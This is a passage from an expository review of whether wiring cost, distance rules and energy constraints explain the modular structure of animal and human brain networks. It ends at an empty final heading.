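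### Monkeys and people

The results for the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, also depend on how finely researchers divide it. Cherniak found that connected areas in macaques, cats and rats were next to each other far more often than in random layouts. *Connectivity optimization and the positioning of cortical areas* (2003) reported that the actual arrangement of eleven areas at the front of the macaque's brain minimises the volume of the axons between them. Kaiser and Hilgetag confirmed this result, but when they examined 95 areas across the macaque cortex, with 2,402 connections, they found a layout with wiring 32 percent shorter than the actual layout's.

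The small set of frontal areas had fewer possible rearrangements, and its areas were densely connected to their neighbours. Many of the long connections run to other lobes, so a study of the frontal areas alone leaves them out. The earlier work also measured distance as the number of areas between two others, which can miss reductions in wiring length that are measurable in millimetres.

Some swaps made on a computer would be impossible in a brain. The macaque's primary visual area covers about 1,200 square millimetres and some other areas only about 50, so exchanging them would push all their neighbours out of place. When Kaiser and Hilgetag allowed swaps only between areas whose sizes differed by no more than 5 percent, the saving fell from 32 to 12.5 percent. But this restriction ruled out 96 percent of the swaps and may have excluded some workable layouts.

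Region size matters even more in the human data. Hayward, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics*, used MRI scans of 280 young adults, with each brain divided into 82 regions. Swapping regions within each hemisphere would shorten the wiring of every brain, by 21.6 percent on average. When only regions of similar volume could swap, the average saving was 3.4 percent. These figures were calculated as if fibres ran straight between regions or, for links between the hemispheres, through the centre of the brain. The actual fibre tracts were on average 78 percent longer than their straight-line distances, so a saving as small as 3.4 percent might disappear if researchers could calculate the real routes.

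In *The Wiring Economy Principle*, Raj and Chen (2011) had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion by letting regions move freely. They averaged the connections of 14 people and placed 90 regions at random on two nested spheres, the outer for the cortex and the inner for deeper structures. A program then moved the regions to reduce the wiring cost, keeping each in its own hemisphere and making regions repel one another so that they would not pile up. From every random start, the regions of each lobe gathered and the lobes settled in the right relative positions. Positions within each lobe varied considerably, so this result is compatible with the savings Hayward and colleagues found by swapping regions.

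The match is less surprising than it looks, because MRI is more likely to miss longer connections. The measured connections therefore partly reflect which regions are close together, and a program that puts connected regions side by side will recover some of the anatomy from this bias alone. Raj and Chen doubt that the bias affects their conclusion, because they expect it to be weaker in studies that ignored connection strength, and those studies gave similar results. But they also found that randomly rewiring 5 percent of the connections destroyed the resemblance to a brain. Errors in tracing fibres could easily affect that many connections. If the method still recovered the anatomy, the errors probably tended to favour links between neighbours rather than being random.

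### Why good placement does not explain modules

Structural modularity depends only on which parts are connected to each other, so moving the parts cannot change it. The two triangles joined by a single link, for example, have a Q of 0.36 however their six nodes are arranged. Suppose the nodes are in a row, one centimetre apart. If one triangle occupies the first three places and the other the last three, with the joining link in the middle, the links total 9 centimetres, which is the shortest possible. If the triangles alternate along the row, the total can be 17 centimetres, but the network still has the same modules.

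Even random connections can have an economical layout. Raj and Chen generated 1,000 random networks with the same connection strengths as the human brain. Moving the regions greatly reduced the wiring cost of these networks. In some of the networks that also kept each region's total connection strength, the cost fell below the brain's.

Raj and Chen also held the regions in their actual positions and rearranged the connections. Programs designed to save wire found networks with a lower wiring cost than the brain's, so the anatomy and a preference for low wiring cost do not determine the connections. They conclude that connectivity determines anatomy, not the reverse. If so, wiring cost would explain where the regions are but not why they form modules.

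The positions of modules are ambiguous evidence for the same reason. *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* found that many neurons in the same module of the worm have their cell bodies close together, though the modules also spread widely along the body. As in the comparison of mammals, neighbours may have formed links because short links use less wire, or selection may have moved the members of existing modules together. Rubinov took a more direct approach in the mouse and the fly, testing whether networks built to save wire have the same modules as real ones.

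### What the extra wire might be for

Kaiser and Hilgetag also kept every neuron or area where it was and reconnected the network with as little wiring as possible. They first joined all the parts with the shortest possible set of links, then added links between the nearest unlinked pairs until the network had its original number. This reduced the total wiring by up to 90 percent and made the networks more clustered. In the macaque, the share of an area's partners that were connected to each other rose from 64 to 77 percent, and in the worm the equivalent figure rose from 17 to 43 percent. If minimizing wiring alone had determined which connections exist, these nervous systems would be more clustered than they are.

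The drawback of the rewired networks was that signals needed more steps to reach their destination. In a row of ten areas connected only to their neighbours, a signal needs nine steps to get from end to end, but a single long link would reduce that to one. The macaque has direct connections between the visual areas at the back of the brain and the frontal lobe. The rewired version had none, so signals had to travel through a series of short links. Kaiser and Hilgetag suggest that fewer steps make processing faster and leave fewer chances for a signal to fail or pick up noise.

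Short paths could explain why the macaque has long links, but not why its areas are where they are. Moving an area changes the length of its connections but not the number of steps between areas, so the macaque could have kept its short paths with 32 percent less wire if the shorter layout were anatomically possible. Hayward and colleagues propose that distances matter for timing. They simulated each region of the human brain as an oscillator, with delays proportional to the distance between regions. In the shorter layouts, synchrony between regions varied about 20 percent less over time, and they regard such variation as useful for switching between tasks. However, they had to use slower signals and weaker connections in the shorter layouts to keep average synchrony the same, and these adjustments may account for part of the difference.

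Edward Bullmore and Olaf Sporns propose that brain organisation is a compromise between keeping resource use low and gaining useful network properties, such as efficient communication and robustness to damage. Hayward and colleagues also draw on this theory. Links within modules are mostly short. Links between distant modules use more resources, but can be worthwhile if they let specialised parts of the brain combine their results quickly. Bullmore and Sporns count modularity among the useful properties, so they do not treat modules purely as a byproduct of saving wire.

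Several findings fit this theory. According to *Prefrontal connectomics*, the connectomes of worms, mice, macaques and humans all have mostly short connections, but more long ones than they would if wiring cost were strictly minimised. Rubinov, Ypma and colleagues (2015), in *Wiring cost and topological participation of the mouse brain connectome*, mapped the mouse brain with 461 tracer injections and found that its wiring cost was above the minimum. The hubs, which carried communication between specialised and spatially compact modules, had especially high wiring costs, as well as high activity in genes associated with learning, memory and behaviour. Rubinov and colleagues conclude that selection for integrating information across the brain favoured the hubs, though a correlation with gene activity cannot establish why they evolved.

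*Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs* tested part of the theory in models of the macaque and worm networks. Low wiring cost alone did not produce hubs. When the model also favoured short paths, it produced a single dominant hub or, with more weight on wiring cost, several regional hubs, as in the real networks.

There is less evidence that selection acted on path length itself. Kaiser and Hilgetag scored each real network's average path length from 0, the shortest that any rewiring could achieve, to 1, the longest. They took the scores, which were close to 0, as a sign that short paths mattered more than short wiring. But randomly connected networks scored between 0.01 and 0.02. Almost any network with enough long links has short paths, so a low score does not show that selection favoured short paths.

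Path length is also a questionable measure of communication, since it assumes that signals take the shortest route. Fakhar, Akarca and colleagues (2025), in *Communication versus computation*, compared this assumption with two others, in which signals spread along several parallel routes or wander at random. They modelled 114 regions of the human cortex as players in a game. The regions began as a ring, each linked to its neighbours. In each of 5,000 rounds, the program picked 16 regions at random and switched the links among them on or off, and a region kept the change only if its payoff rose:

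$$P_i = -\alpha \sum_j \Omega_{ij} - \sum_j A_{ij} D_{ij}$$

In this simplified form, $\Omega_{ij}$ measures how hard it is for signals to pass between regions $i$ and $j$, $D_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if they are linked and 0 if not. $\alpha$ sets how much communication matters relative to wiring, and Fakhar and colleagues adjusted it until the networks had as many links as the networks of 70 scanned adults.

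The game tended to produce networks with better communication and lower wiring cost than the human brain. This is a problem for the simplest version of the trade-off theory, because if the brain were the best compromise between these two goals, no network could beat it on both. The payoff based on shortest paths also made the networks drift toward random wiring, while payoffs based on wandering signals or parallel routes produced more brain-like networks. If communication did shape the connectome, the number of steps on the shortest path is probably the wrong measure of communication.

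Fakhar and colleagues suggest that the brain's extra wiring improves computation. They used each network as a reservoir, in which training adjusts only the output, and measured how well it retained past inputs. The human networks had the highest memory capacity, followed by those that had evolved to use parallel routes. They tested only one task, though, and they cite earlier studies in which artificial networks with brain-like wiring performed at best as well as randomly wired ones. Researchers also risk explaining any amount of excess wire by finding some task at which the brain's network does well. A stronger test would include memory capacity in the payoff from the start and check whether the resulting networks had the brain's hubs and modules.

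## Statistical tests on connectomes: whether distance and cost reproduce the modules

In placement studies, researchers move a brain's parts but keep its connections, so its modules cannot change. Other researchers leave every neuron or area in place, replace the connections with random ones of the same total wiring cost, and check whether the real modules reappear. If they do, the positions of the parts and a limited supply of wire are enough to account for the modules. Otherwise, something else helped determine which connections exist.

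### How to randomise a brain without changing its wiring cost

A null model is a set of networks that share chosen features with the real one and are otherwise random. The shuffled networks used to calculate Qm are a null model that keeps each node's degree but not the lengths of its links. Samu, Seth and Nowotny (2014), in *Influence of Wiring Cost on the Large-Scale Architecture of Human Cortical Connectivity*, found that such shuffling raised the average connection length in a human cortical network from 28 to 76 millimetres.

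One remedy is to shuffle the links while limiting their length. A program picks two links at random, A–B and C–D, and replaces them with A–C and B–D, so that every area keeps its number of links. Samu and colleagues accepted a swap only if no area's total connection length rose above its original value. After about 180,000 swaps, the average length was still 28 millimetres.

Another remedy is to calculate a probability for every possible link. Many sets of probabilities give each node the right average degree and the network the right average length. Researchers choose the set with the highest entropy, which adds the least further pattern. For links that are either present or absent, it has the form

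$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,a_i + a_j + d_{ij}/d_0}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between nodes $i$ and $j$, $d_0$ sets how quickly links become rarer with distance, and $a_i$ is low for nodes with many links. If $a_i + a_j = 0$, the probability of a link is 0.27 between nodes $d_0$ apart and 0.05 between nodes $3d_0$ apart. Networks drawn this way match the real degrees and total length only on average, whereas shuffling can match them in every network.

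The next step is to find the modules of the random networks and compare them with the real ones. The usual measure is normalised mutual information, or NMI:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(R,M)}{H(R)+H(M)}$$

$H(R)$ is the entropy of the real network's division into modules, which measures our uncertainty about the module of a randomly chosen area. $H(M)$ is the entropy of the random network's division. $I(R,M)$ is how much knowing an area's module in one network reduces the uncertainty about its module in the other. NMI is 1 if the two divisions are identical and 0 if one gives no information about the other.

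NMI can be much lower than the share of areas in the right module. Suppose a brain has eight areas in two modules of four, and a random network has the same modules except that one area from each is swapped. Six of the eight areas are in the right module, but NMI is only 0.19. If two areas from each module are swapped, half the areas are still in the right module, which is what guessing would achieve, and NMI is 0.

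### The mouse and the fly

Rubinov applied this test to two connectomes that biologists had mapped by labelling neurons and following their fibres under a microscope. The mouse connectome had 112 areas and 53 percent of all possible links between them, while the fly connectome had 49 areas and 83 percent. With so many links, modules depend mainly on their strength. In each animal, Rubinov found seven small modules nested within four larger ones.

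The analysis compared three kinds of model network with the real one. It defined a connection's wiring cost as its length multiplied by its estimated capacity, so a thick bundle had a higher wiring cost than a thin one of the same length. The first model had the lowest possible wiring cost, because Rubinov kept the real connection strengths but gave the strongest to the shortest pathways. The second had a realistic wiring cost. A program shuffled the connections and then kept swapping them, increasingly favouring swaps that brought each area's wiring cost closer to its real value. The third ignored distance but kept the total strength of each area's connections, which identifies the hubs, and the total strength of the connections inside each of the seven small modules.

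The table gives the median NMI between the modules of these networks and the seven real ones.

| Model network | Mouse | Fly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible wiring cost | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Realistic wiring cost | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Real module and hub strengths | 0.85 | 0.84 |

An NMI of about 0.84 is close to the practical maximum. Rubinov also built networks that kept the strength of the connections between modules, and these scored no higher, because random variation changes some of the modules that the search finds. If seven modules were equal in size and the errors were random, an NMI of 0.85 would mean that about 5 percent of areas were in the wrong module, 0.68 about 13 percent, and 0.43 about 29 percent. Networks with a realistic cost therefore keep much of the real division. But in the mouse their scores varied widely, and at least a quarter of the networks scored 0, probably because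 they had no stable modules. The fly's scores also overstate the match, since two unrelated divisions of 49 areas into seven equal modules would have an average NMI of about 0.24.

Making the wiring cost more realistic made the modules less realistic. The model with the lowest cost puts its strongest connections between neighbours, and many modules consist of neighbours. Raising the cost to the real level means moving strength to longer connections. In the random networks, this weakened the modules, and in both animals every module had weaker internal connections than in the real brain. Real brains have the same wiring cost but combine long connections with strong modules.

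The lowest-cost networks also best matched the modules at the edge of the brain, such as the mouse's brainstem and cerebellum and the fly's optic lobes. These are physically separate from the rest, so proximity alone is nearly enough to identify them. The match was worst where modules intertwine near the centre, as in the mouse's olfactory and hippocampal areas and the fly's central complex.

Rubinov gave the third model the strength of the connections inside each real module, so its high scores are not evidence about the origin of modules. They do show that the method can recover the modules when a model contains enough information, so a failed search alone does not explain the low scores for realistic cost. The third model also reproduced features that Rubinov had not built into it. It matched the four larger modules with an NMI of 0.71 in both animals, whereas networks with realistic wiring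 costs and hub strengths reached only 0.22 in the mouse and 0.18 in the fly. It also reproduced the rich clubs, which are groups of hubs with dense connections to one another. Rubinov concludes that rich clubs and nested modules are byproducts of having modules and hubs, which leaves open what produced the modules themselves.

The result rules out the strongest version of the cost explanation, in which the positions of the areas and the amount of wire determine the modules, but selection against wiring may still have helped produce them. Rubinov's random networks have no task, whereas in the simulations by Clune and colleagues the task determined which links a network could lose without performing worse. A brain selected for both task performance and low wiring cost could have modules that neither pressure alone would predict.

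Repeated swapping is not guaranteed to sample all suitable networks evenly. Rubinov used an independent method to check the model with module and hub strengths and got similar results, but that method could not handle wiring costs, so the scores for realistic cost depend on a single way of generating random networks.

### The human cortex has a similar Q but different modules

Samu and colleagues combined MRI data from five people into one network of 998 cortical regions with 17,865 links, or 3.6 percent of those possible. They compared it with three sets of random networks in which each region kept its original number of links. They ignored distance in the first set and preserved each region's total connection length in the second. In the third, they swapped links only when doing so shortened the wiring, which reduced the average connection length by 30 percent.

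The cortex had a Q of 0.558, compared with 0.087 for the networks that ignored distance. The networks that preserved connection lengths averaged 0.477, so lengths and degrees together account for about 83 percent of the difference. The networks with shortened wiring reached 0.567, which was not significantly different from the cortex's value. As in the mouse and the fly, a network with less wire than the brain resembled it more closely than a random network with the same amount of wire as the brain.

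The length-preserving networks appear to have been shuffled enough for these figures to be meaningful. They shared 49 percent of their links with the cortex, but they shared nearly as many, 47 percent, with one another. Short links are limited in number, so any networks with such short wiring must have many links in common. The networks with shortened wiring are less independent of the cortex, because each link was swapped only about once on average and 67 percent of their links were also in the cortex.

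Matching Q is much easier than matching the modules. Samu and colleagues scored how consistently each cortical region's module reappeared in the random networks, with 1 meaning identical modules. The average was 0.235 for the networks with shortened wiring, 0.202 for those that preserved lengths and 0.007 for those that ignored distance. They caution that the score does not measure the exact amount of overlap, but it clearly separates the three sets. Taking distance into account greatly improves the match, yet most modules in the random networks still differ considerably from the real ones. The best-preserved modules included the areas that control movement and receive touch signals, and large parts of the temporal lobe.

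Samu and colleagues take the excess modularity of the cortex as a sign that its modules are useful. This is plausible, but the comparison shows only that degrees and connection lengths do not explain all of the modularity. Growth by copying, the history of a lineage or some unmeasured constraint could also raise Q above that of the random networks.

### Looking for modules after subtracting distance

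Distance can also enter the definition of Q itself. The score from the beginning of this account is equivalent to a sum over all pairs of nodes:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2L}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - P_{ij}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

$A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if not, $P_{ij}$ is the number of links expected between them by chance, and $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if they belong to the same module and 0 if not. Normally, $P_{ij}$ depends only on the degrees of the two nodes. If it also falls with distance, a link between nearby areas adds little to Q, because it would probably have occurred by chance, while a link between distant areas adds almost its full value. Modules that came entirely from a preference for short links should then disappear.

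Distance and cost do not reproduce the modules in the macaque connectome. In *Mesoscopic architecture enhances communication across the macaque connectome revealing structure-function correspondence*, Pathak, Menon and Sinha (2022) analysed 266 areas and 2,602 links from several hundred tracing studies. The ordinary modularity score gave five modules, four of which included the main areas for a particular sense, such as vision or hearing. The probability of a link was inversely proportional to distance. After accounting for this, they found seven modules. The normalized mutual information between the two divisions was 0.6, where 1 means identical.

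To see how well the two ways of finding modules would agree if distance were the only cause of the modules, researchers generated 100 random networks with the same areas, the same number of links and the same fall in link probability with distance. The two methods agreed much less in these networks than in the macaque. One of the macaque's five modules joins auditory areas in the temporal lobe with distant areas in the prefrontal cortex.

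Subtracting the effect of distance may remove too much. Pathak and colleagues estimated that effect from the macaque network, in which most modules are compact. If areas in a module were linked for some other reason and happened to be close together, their links would still count as an effect of distance. Weaknesses in the data could bias the result in the opposite direction. The data come from more than 400 studies with different methods and record only whether a link exists. If anatomists have looked for links within well-studied systems such as vision more often than between systems, unexamined links between systems would count as missing and make the network appear more modular.

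Betzel, Medaglia and colleagues (2017), in *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks*, used the same approach on diffusion MRI scans of 30 adults, with each brain divided into 1,014 regions. Their expected number of links fell exponentially with distance:

$$P_{ij} = \min\left(1,\ \alpha e^{-\beta D_{ij}}\right)$$

$D_{ij}$ is the straight-line distance, $\beta$ is the penalty on length, and $\alpha$ sets how common links are overall. Betzel and colleagues chose the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that gave the right number of links and made the observed network most probable.

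The ordinary score divided the brain into four large modules. The new one produced 82, of which 64 had fewer than ten regions. Statistical tests supported 31 of the 82, which together contained 731 regions. For their size, these modules covered greater distances than the ordinary ones. Many spanned both hemispheres, and some of the largest resembled known functional systems, such as the default mode network, which is active when people think about themselves or their past. The largest modules also appeared consistently in individual brains.

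Human brains therefore have groupings among their long connections that a distance rule does not predict. The new modules are different groups of regions from the four ordinary ones, so this does not show that the ordinary modules have a cause other than distance. The numbers are also not directly comparable, because Betzel and colleagues searched at a finer resolution with the new score. Some of the modules that span both hemispheres may reflect the corpus callosum, which links corresponding areas on the two sides however far apart they are.

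*Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* tested the effect of position more simply, in the worm *C. elegans*. The network of 279 neurons had six modules and a Q of 0.491, compared with an average of 0.258 for networks with shuffled links. Treating the ganglia and the ventral nerve cord as the modules gave a Q of only 0.203, although it should have been high if neurons mainly connected to their neighbours. The NMI between this division and the six modules was 0.376. Shared ancestry did not explain the modules either. Based on the complete sequence of cell divisions that produces each neuron, which is known for this worm, neurons in the same module were only slightly more closely related than neurons in different ones.

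This test locates each neuron by its cell body, which is a weakness because worm neurons make their connections along one or two long fibres. Two neurons from different ganglia can connect where their fibres run side by side, so some modules that look scattered on a map of cell bodies may consist of neurons with neighbouring fibres.

The researchers also shuffled the worm's links while keeping the number of links per neuron the same. They then calculated each shuffled network's wiring cost and its communication efficiency, which is higher when signals need fewer steps. The real network had a higher wiring cost than equally efficient shuffled networks. This held even with a second measure of cost, which counted only the distance to a neuron's farthest partner because one fibre can serve many connections. A compromise between short wiring and short paths therefore does not fully explain the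 worm's connections. The researchers suggest that the worm needs the unexplained structure to process information, though they infer this from the failure of the other explanations.

### What a distance rule gets right

Models based on distance have nevertheless had considerable success. Many rely on the exponential distance rule, which says that the number of connections declines exponentially with their length, as Horvát and colleagues measured in mice and macaques. Mária Ercsey-Ravasz and others had already used the rule to build a network model for the macaque, and Henderson, Robinson and others have built related models from the geometry of the cortex.

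Péntek and Ercsey-Ravasz (2025), in *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*, tested the model on the fly. They measured the main cable of about 103,000 neurons, from the dendrites to the axon's endings. The number of neurons fell by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, for every 0.03 millimetres of straight-line distance. To build a random network of the fly's 75 brain regions, their program repeatedly drew a length from this exponential distribution, picked a random pair of regions about that far apart, and added a connection in a random direction. It stopped when as many pairs of regions were linked as in the real brain.

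The model reproduced the average number of steps between regions, the clustering, the numbers of one-way and two-way links, and how often each pattern of links among three regions occurs. Péntek and Ercsey-Ravasz also tried other rates of decline, and for most of these features the best match was at or near the rate they had measured in the axons. This is better evidence than a good fit alone, because they did not choose the rate to fit the network. According to *Predictability of cortico-cortical connections in the mammalian brain*, the same kind of model reproduces many features of the mouse and macaque cortex, including their patterns of links among three areas and their densely connected cores.

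The random fly networks also had modules made of neighbouring regions, but these modules differed from the fly's own. The model did not predict which regions had the most links. It produced far too few very large groups in which every region is linked to every other, whereas the real network had 31 such groups of 43 regions each. It also did not explain why connections between two regions are often much stronger in one direction than in the other, because distance is the same in both directions.

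Distance rules also fall short when the nodes are single neurons. Salova and Kovács (2024), in *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure*, studied pieces of fly, mouse and human brain about a millimetre across. A model based on distance alone gave the hubs too few connections. In the mouse, the best-connected neuron had 881 partners, about ten times as many as the model predicted. A model based on degrees alone reproduced the hubs, but its connected mouse neurons were on average 2.6 times too far apart. The formula given earlier, which preserves both degrees and total wiring length, did better than either model on most measures, including counts of triangles and other small patterns.

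Even this combined model often linked neurons that do not touch and so cannot form a synapse. In the fly, 32 percent of the links it created were between neurons in contact, compared with 53 percent in the human sample and 64 percent in the mouse. The model also takes each neuron's number of partners from the data, so it does not explain why some neurons have many more than others.

The trade-off theory of Bullmore and Sporns offers a reason for hubs, and *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs* tested whether a trade-off can also reproduce the modules. The researchers kept 103 macaque areas and 276 worm neurons in their real positions, started from random connections, and had a program rearrange them to minimise

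$$F = (1-\alpha)\,G + \alpha\,W$$

$G$ is the number of steps between nodes, summed over all pairs, $W$ is the total length of the connections, and $\alpha$ sets the importance of saving wire. Across a wide range of settings, about 15 percent of macaque areas were in a different module than in the real brain. In the worm, the best setting put nearly 23 percent of neurons in the wrong module.

The modules formed because the nodes are unevenly distributed. The macaque's areas fall into two spatial clusters and the worm's neurons into three, and saving wire keeps most links within these clusters. The match with the real networks was best when the program also favoured short paths strongly enough to require some long links between clusters. Minimising wiring alone produced no clear modules in the worm. The networks with realistic path lengths could have much less wiring than the real ones, so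 the model fails Rubinov's test of reproducing the modules with a realistic amount of wiring.

Other models add a rule about the network itself. The trade-off paper describes an earlier study that made links more likely between areas that were close together and shared many partners, and obtained modularity similar to that of human functional networks. Functional networks link areas whose activity rises and falls together, whether or not a fibre joins them. A preference for shared partners also favours clusters directly, because if A and B both have links to C, the rule tends to join A and B, which makes the group denser. This model's success suggests that distance alone is not enough to produce the modularity, but it does not explain why brains would follow the second rule.

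Similarity in tissue between areas may also help explain modules. According to *Generative models for network neuroscience*, unusually high wiring costs in some parts of the cortex have led researchers to include the arrangement of cells as well as distance in their models. *A blueprint of mammalian cortical connectomes* found that distance partly explained which links exist in several mammals. In the same study, tissue similarity affected links in the cat and the macaque, had a weaker effect in the mouse and had no detectable effect in the marmoset, which is a primate like the macaque. Because its effect differs so much between species, tissue similarity is unlikely to be a general cause of modules.

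### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they judge success by different standards. A model can match the brain's Q and still put many areas in the wrong modules. A network can also have a high Q without having modules with real borders, as the ring of 200 nodes shows. Betzel and colleagues built several artificial networks, and one based only on distance had a higher Q than those with two or four built-in modules.

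Studies that compare module membership can interpret similar results in opposite ways. If the modules within each animal were equal in size, an error rate of 15 percent for the macaque's two modules would correspond to an NMI of about 0.39, and 23 percent for the worm's four modules to about 0.43. The trade-off paper treats these matches as support for its model, while Rubinov treats a score of 0.43 in the mouse as a failure, partly because expectations differ. A score of this size is far above chance, so distance clearly matters, but many areas are still placed in the wrong modules.

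The results also depend on how the connectome was mapped. Diffusion MRI tends to miss long connections, so a model that favours short links will fit MRI data better than it fits the brain. In the network that Samu and colleagues used, 62 percent of the links were among the shortest possible. Betzel and colleagues gave their average network the same mix of link lengths as the individual scans, but this cannot restore connections that the scans missed. Tracing detects long connections much more reliably, and Rubinov's test, in which realistic cost did poorly, used tracer data. But these studies also differ in species, number of regions and method of analysis, so nobody can say how much of the disagreement comes from MRI. Applying the same null model to tracer and MRI data from the same species would help settle this.

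The choice of null model can change the answer even for a single connectome. Samu and colleagues preserved each region's connection length, Betzel and colleagues preserved only the total number of links, and Rubinov also took the capacity of connections into account. Almost any feature of a brain looks special against a null model that preserves very little, while a model that preserves almost everything will reproduce the modules because hardly any other networks meet its conditions. Rubinov's model with module strengths is close to the second kind, and so, to a lesser degree, are the networks with shortened wiring, which kept two thirds of the cortex's links.

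Even a distance rule that reproduced every module would not prove that selection for low wiring cost had created them. Péntek and Ercsey-Ravasz cite theoretical work in which densely packing fibres that cannot overlap produces an exponential distribution of link lengths. Growing axons may also meet nearby targets first. In both cases, a brain would have mostly short connections whether or not longer ones reduced the animal's chances of survival. To attribute the modules to selection, researchers would also have to show that wiring cost affects how quickly connections become rarer with distance.

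## Energy use: what neurons spend and when saving energy separates their jobs

Placement studies and null models deal with the resources needed to have connections, but using those connections also takes energy. Selection to reduce this energy use could shape a nervous system differently, by changing how much its neurons fire and what each one responds to.

### Where the energy goes

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and nearly 50 percent in infants, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). Cells carry this energy in a molecule called ATP. Some of the ATP goes to upkeep, such as replacing proteins and keeping resting neurons electrically charged, and some powers signals. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* (Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston, 2013) estimates that signalling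 uses 20 to 60 percent of the brain's energy. Halving this signalling would therefore save a person 2 to 6 percent of the body's energy. Natural selection could easily act on a difference of that size, although most animals would save less because their brains use a smaller share of the body's energy.

Signalling uses energy mainly in two places, the axon and the synapses. When a neuron fires, a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels along its axon. Sodium ions flow into the axon during the spike, and molecular pumps then use ATP to push them out. At the synapses, the spike releases a chemical transmitter that opens channels in the receiving neuron. More ions flow in through these channels, and pumps have to remove them too.

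Attwell and Laughlin published an influential energy budget for rat grey matter in 2001. They assumed an average of four spikes per second and assigned 47 percent of the energy to spikes, 34 percent to currents in the receiving neurons and 13 percent to resting neurons and their supporting cells, according to the review *Synapses* (2022). The remaining 6 percent went to recycling transmitter and handling calcium. The figure for spikes was too high because it was based on the squid giant axon, where sodium flows in while potassium is already flowing out. The two currents partly cancel, and the pumps have to reverse both. *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* (2010) puts the efficiency of spikes at 25 percent in the squid axon and 80 percent in mouse cortical neurons.

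Later energy budgets attribute a larger share to synapses. *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that excitatory synaptic currents use about 57 percent of the energy for electrical signalling in grey matter, and spikes about 23 percent. The synaptic share may be higher still, since *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* (2025) suggests that earlier budgets underestimated the energy used to recycle the packets that hold transmitter. Because a spike sets off currents at many synapses, a neuron that fires less saves energy in its own axon and in the neurons it contacts.

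Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, separated the energy used for computation, in which a neuron combines its inputs, from the energy used for communication, which consists of sending spikes and releasing transmitter. Of the 20 watts the human brain receives as glucose, computation in the cortex used only 0.1 watts of ATP, while long-distance communication used 3.5 watts. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier budgets because the categories differ. They suggest that a brain under pressure to save energy would save the most by sending fewer signals or using less energy for each one.

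Energy use could favour modules if groups of neurons that exchange most of their signals locally need less energy to communicate, but the energy budget doesn't compare such groups with others. A neuron with 1,000 synapses inside its own module sets off as many synaptic currents as one with 1,000 synapses spread across the brain. The second neuron needs longer axons, which the wiring constraint already covers. Levy and Calvert's two predictions of how many synaptic transmissions a neuron needs before it fires were fairly close, at 2,500 and 2,000. If energy helps set that number, it affects how many inputs a neuron uses, but modularity depends on which neurons supply them.

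### What hungry mice give up

Energy budgets show that signalling uses a lot of energy, but not that neurons try to save it. Padamsey and colleagues tested whether neurons save energy by restricting the food of adult male mice until they had lost 15 percent of their body weight, over two to three weeks. The mice could eat until they were full before each recording, so the results reflect long-term scarcity and not momentary hunger. The researchers then recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex while the mice watched a film of natural scenes.

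Excitatory synaptic currents were 29 percent smaller in the food-restricted mice, which implies that reversing them took 29 percent less ATP. A fluorescent sensor confirmed that the cells were using ATP more slowly. Yet the neurons fired as often as before. Their membranes had become more responsive to current, and their resting voltage had moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold for a spike, so a smaller input could make them fire.

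This saving made vision less precise. Neurons in this area respond best to edges at a particular angle, but because their resting voltage was so close to threshold, random fluctuations more often triggered spikes at other angles. Neurons responded to a 32 percent broader range of angles, and the mice were worse at telling similar patterns apart. Giving them leptin, a hormone that signals how much fat the body has stored, restored the precision of their vision.

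The effect is less general than this first study suggested. In a follow-up, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024) found that ATP use during vision fell by 24 percent in males and 12 percent in females, but the drop in females was not statistically significant. Leptin fell by 72 percent in males and only 28 percent in females, which may explain why the sexes differed. A smaller saving in females is still possible, since the study may have had too few animals to detect it.

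These experiments are good evidence that energy matters to neurons, because male mice gave up useful vision to save energy. But the experiments offer little support for the idea that saving energy creates modules. The mice saved energy by passing less current through each channel at their synapses, and there was no sign that they had fewer connections. Their neurons also became less selective, which does not suggest specialisation. A change over a few weeks in an adult animal also does not show what selection for lower energy use would do over many generations.

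### Why a mixed neuron can need a higher baseline

A mathematical theory gives a more specific reason why saving energy might separate the jobs of neurons. It starts from the fact that a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes per second. Suppose a neuron represents how far an animal has turned, with left as negative and right as positive. If its firing rate rises and falls in proportion to the turn, it needs a baseline rate when the animal faces straight ahead so that it can slow down for a left turn, and this baseline uses energy all the time.

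Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, asked which code uses the least energy when neurons represent several variables. In their basic model, the firing rate of neuron $j$ is a weighted sum of the variables plus a baseline, and $M_{jk}$ is the weight that the neuron gives to variable $k$. The variables are statistically independent, so the value of one carries no information about the others. Each has an average of 0, a variance of $\sigma^2$ and a range from $-a$ to $a$. Energy is the average of the squared firing rates, added up over all neurons. To prevent the neurons from saving energy by falling silent, the model fixes the total variance of their firing at $C$. With the lowest possible baselines, the energy is

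$$E = \left(1 + \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\right)C + a^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k \neq l}|M_{jk}||M_{jl}|$$

The first term is the same for every code. The second is zero only if no neuron gives weight to two variables, so any mixing increases energy use. The code that uses the least energy therefore has separate neurons for separate variables.

Whittington and colleagues also trained artificial networks to turn mixtures of six independent variables into other mixtures of them. With non-negative activity and penalties on both activity and connection strength, individual units came to represent single variables. When the researchers removed any one of these constraints, units represented mixtures of variables instead. A penalty that only encouraged most units to be silent did not separate the variables either, so sparse activity does not explain the result.

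### When mixing saves energy

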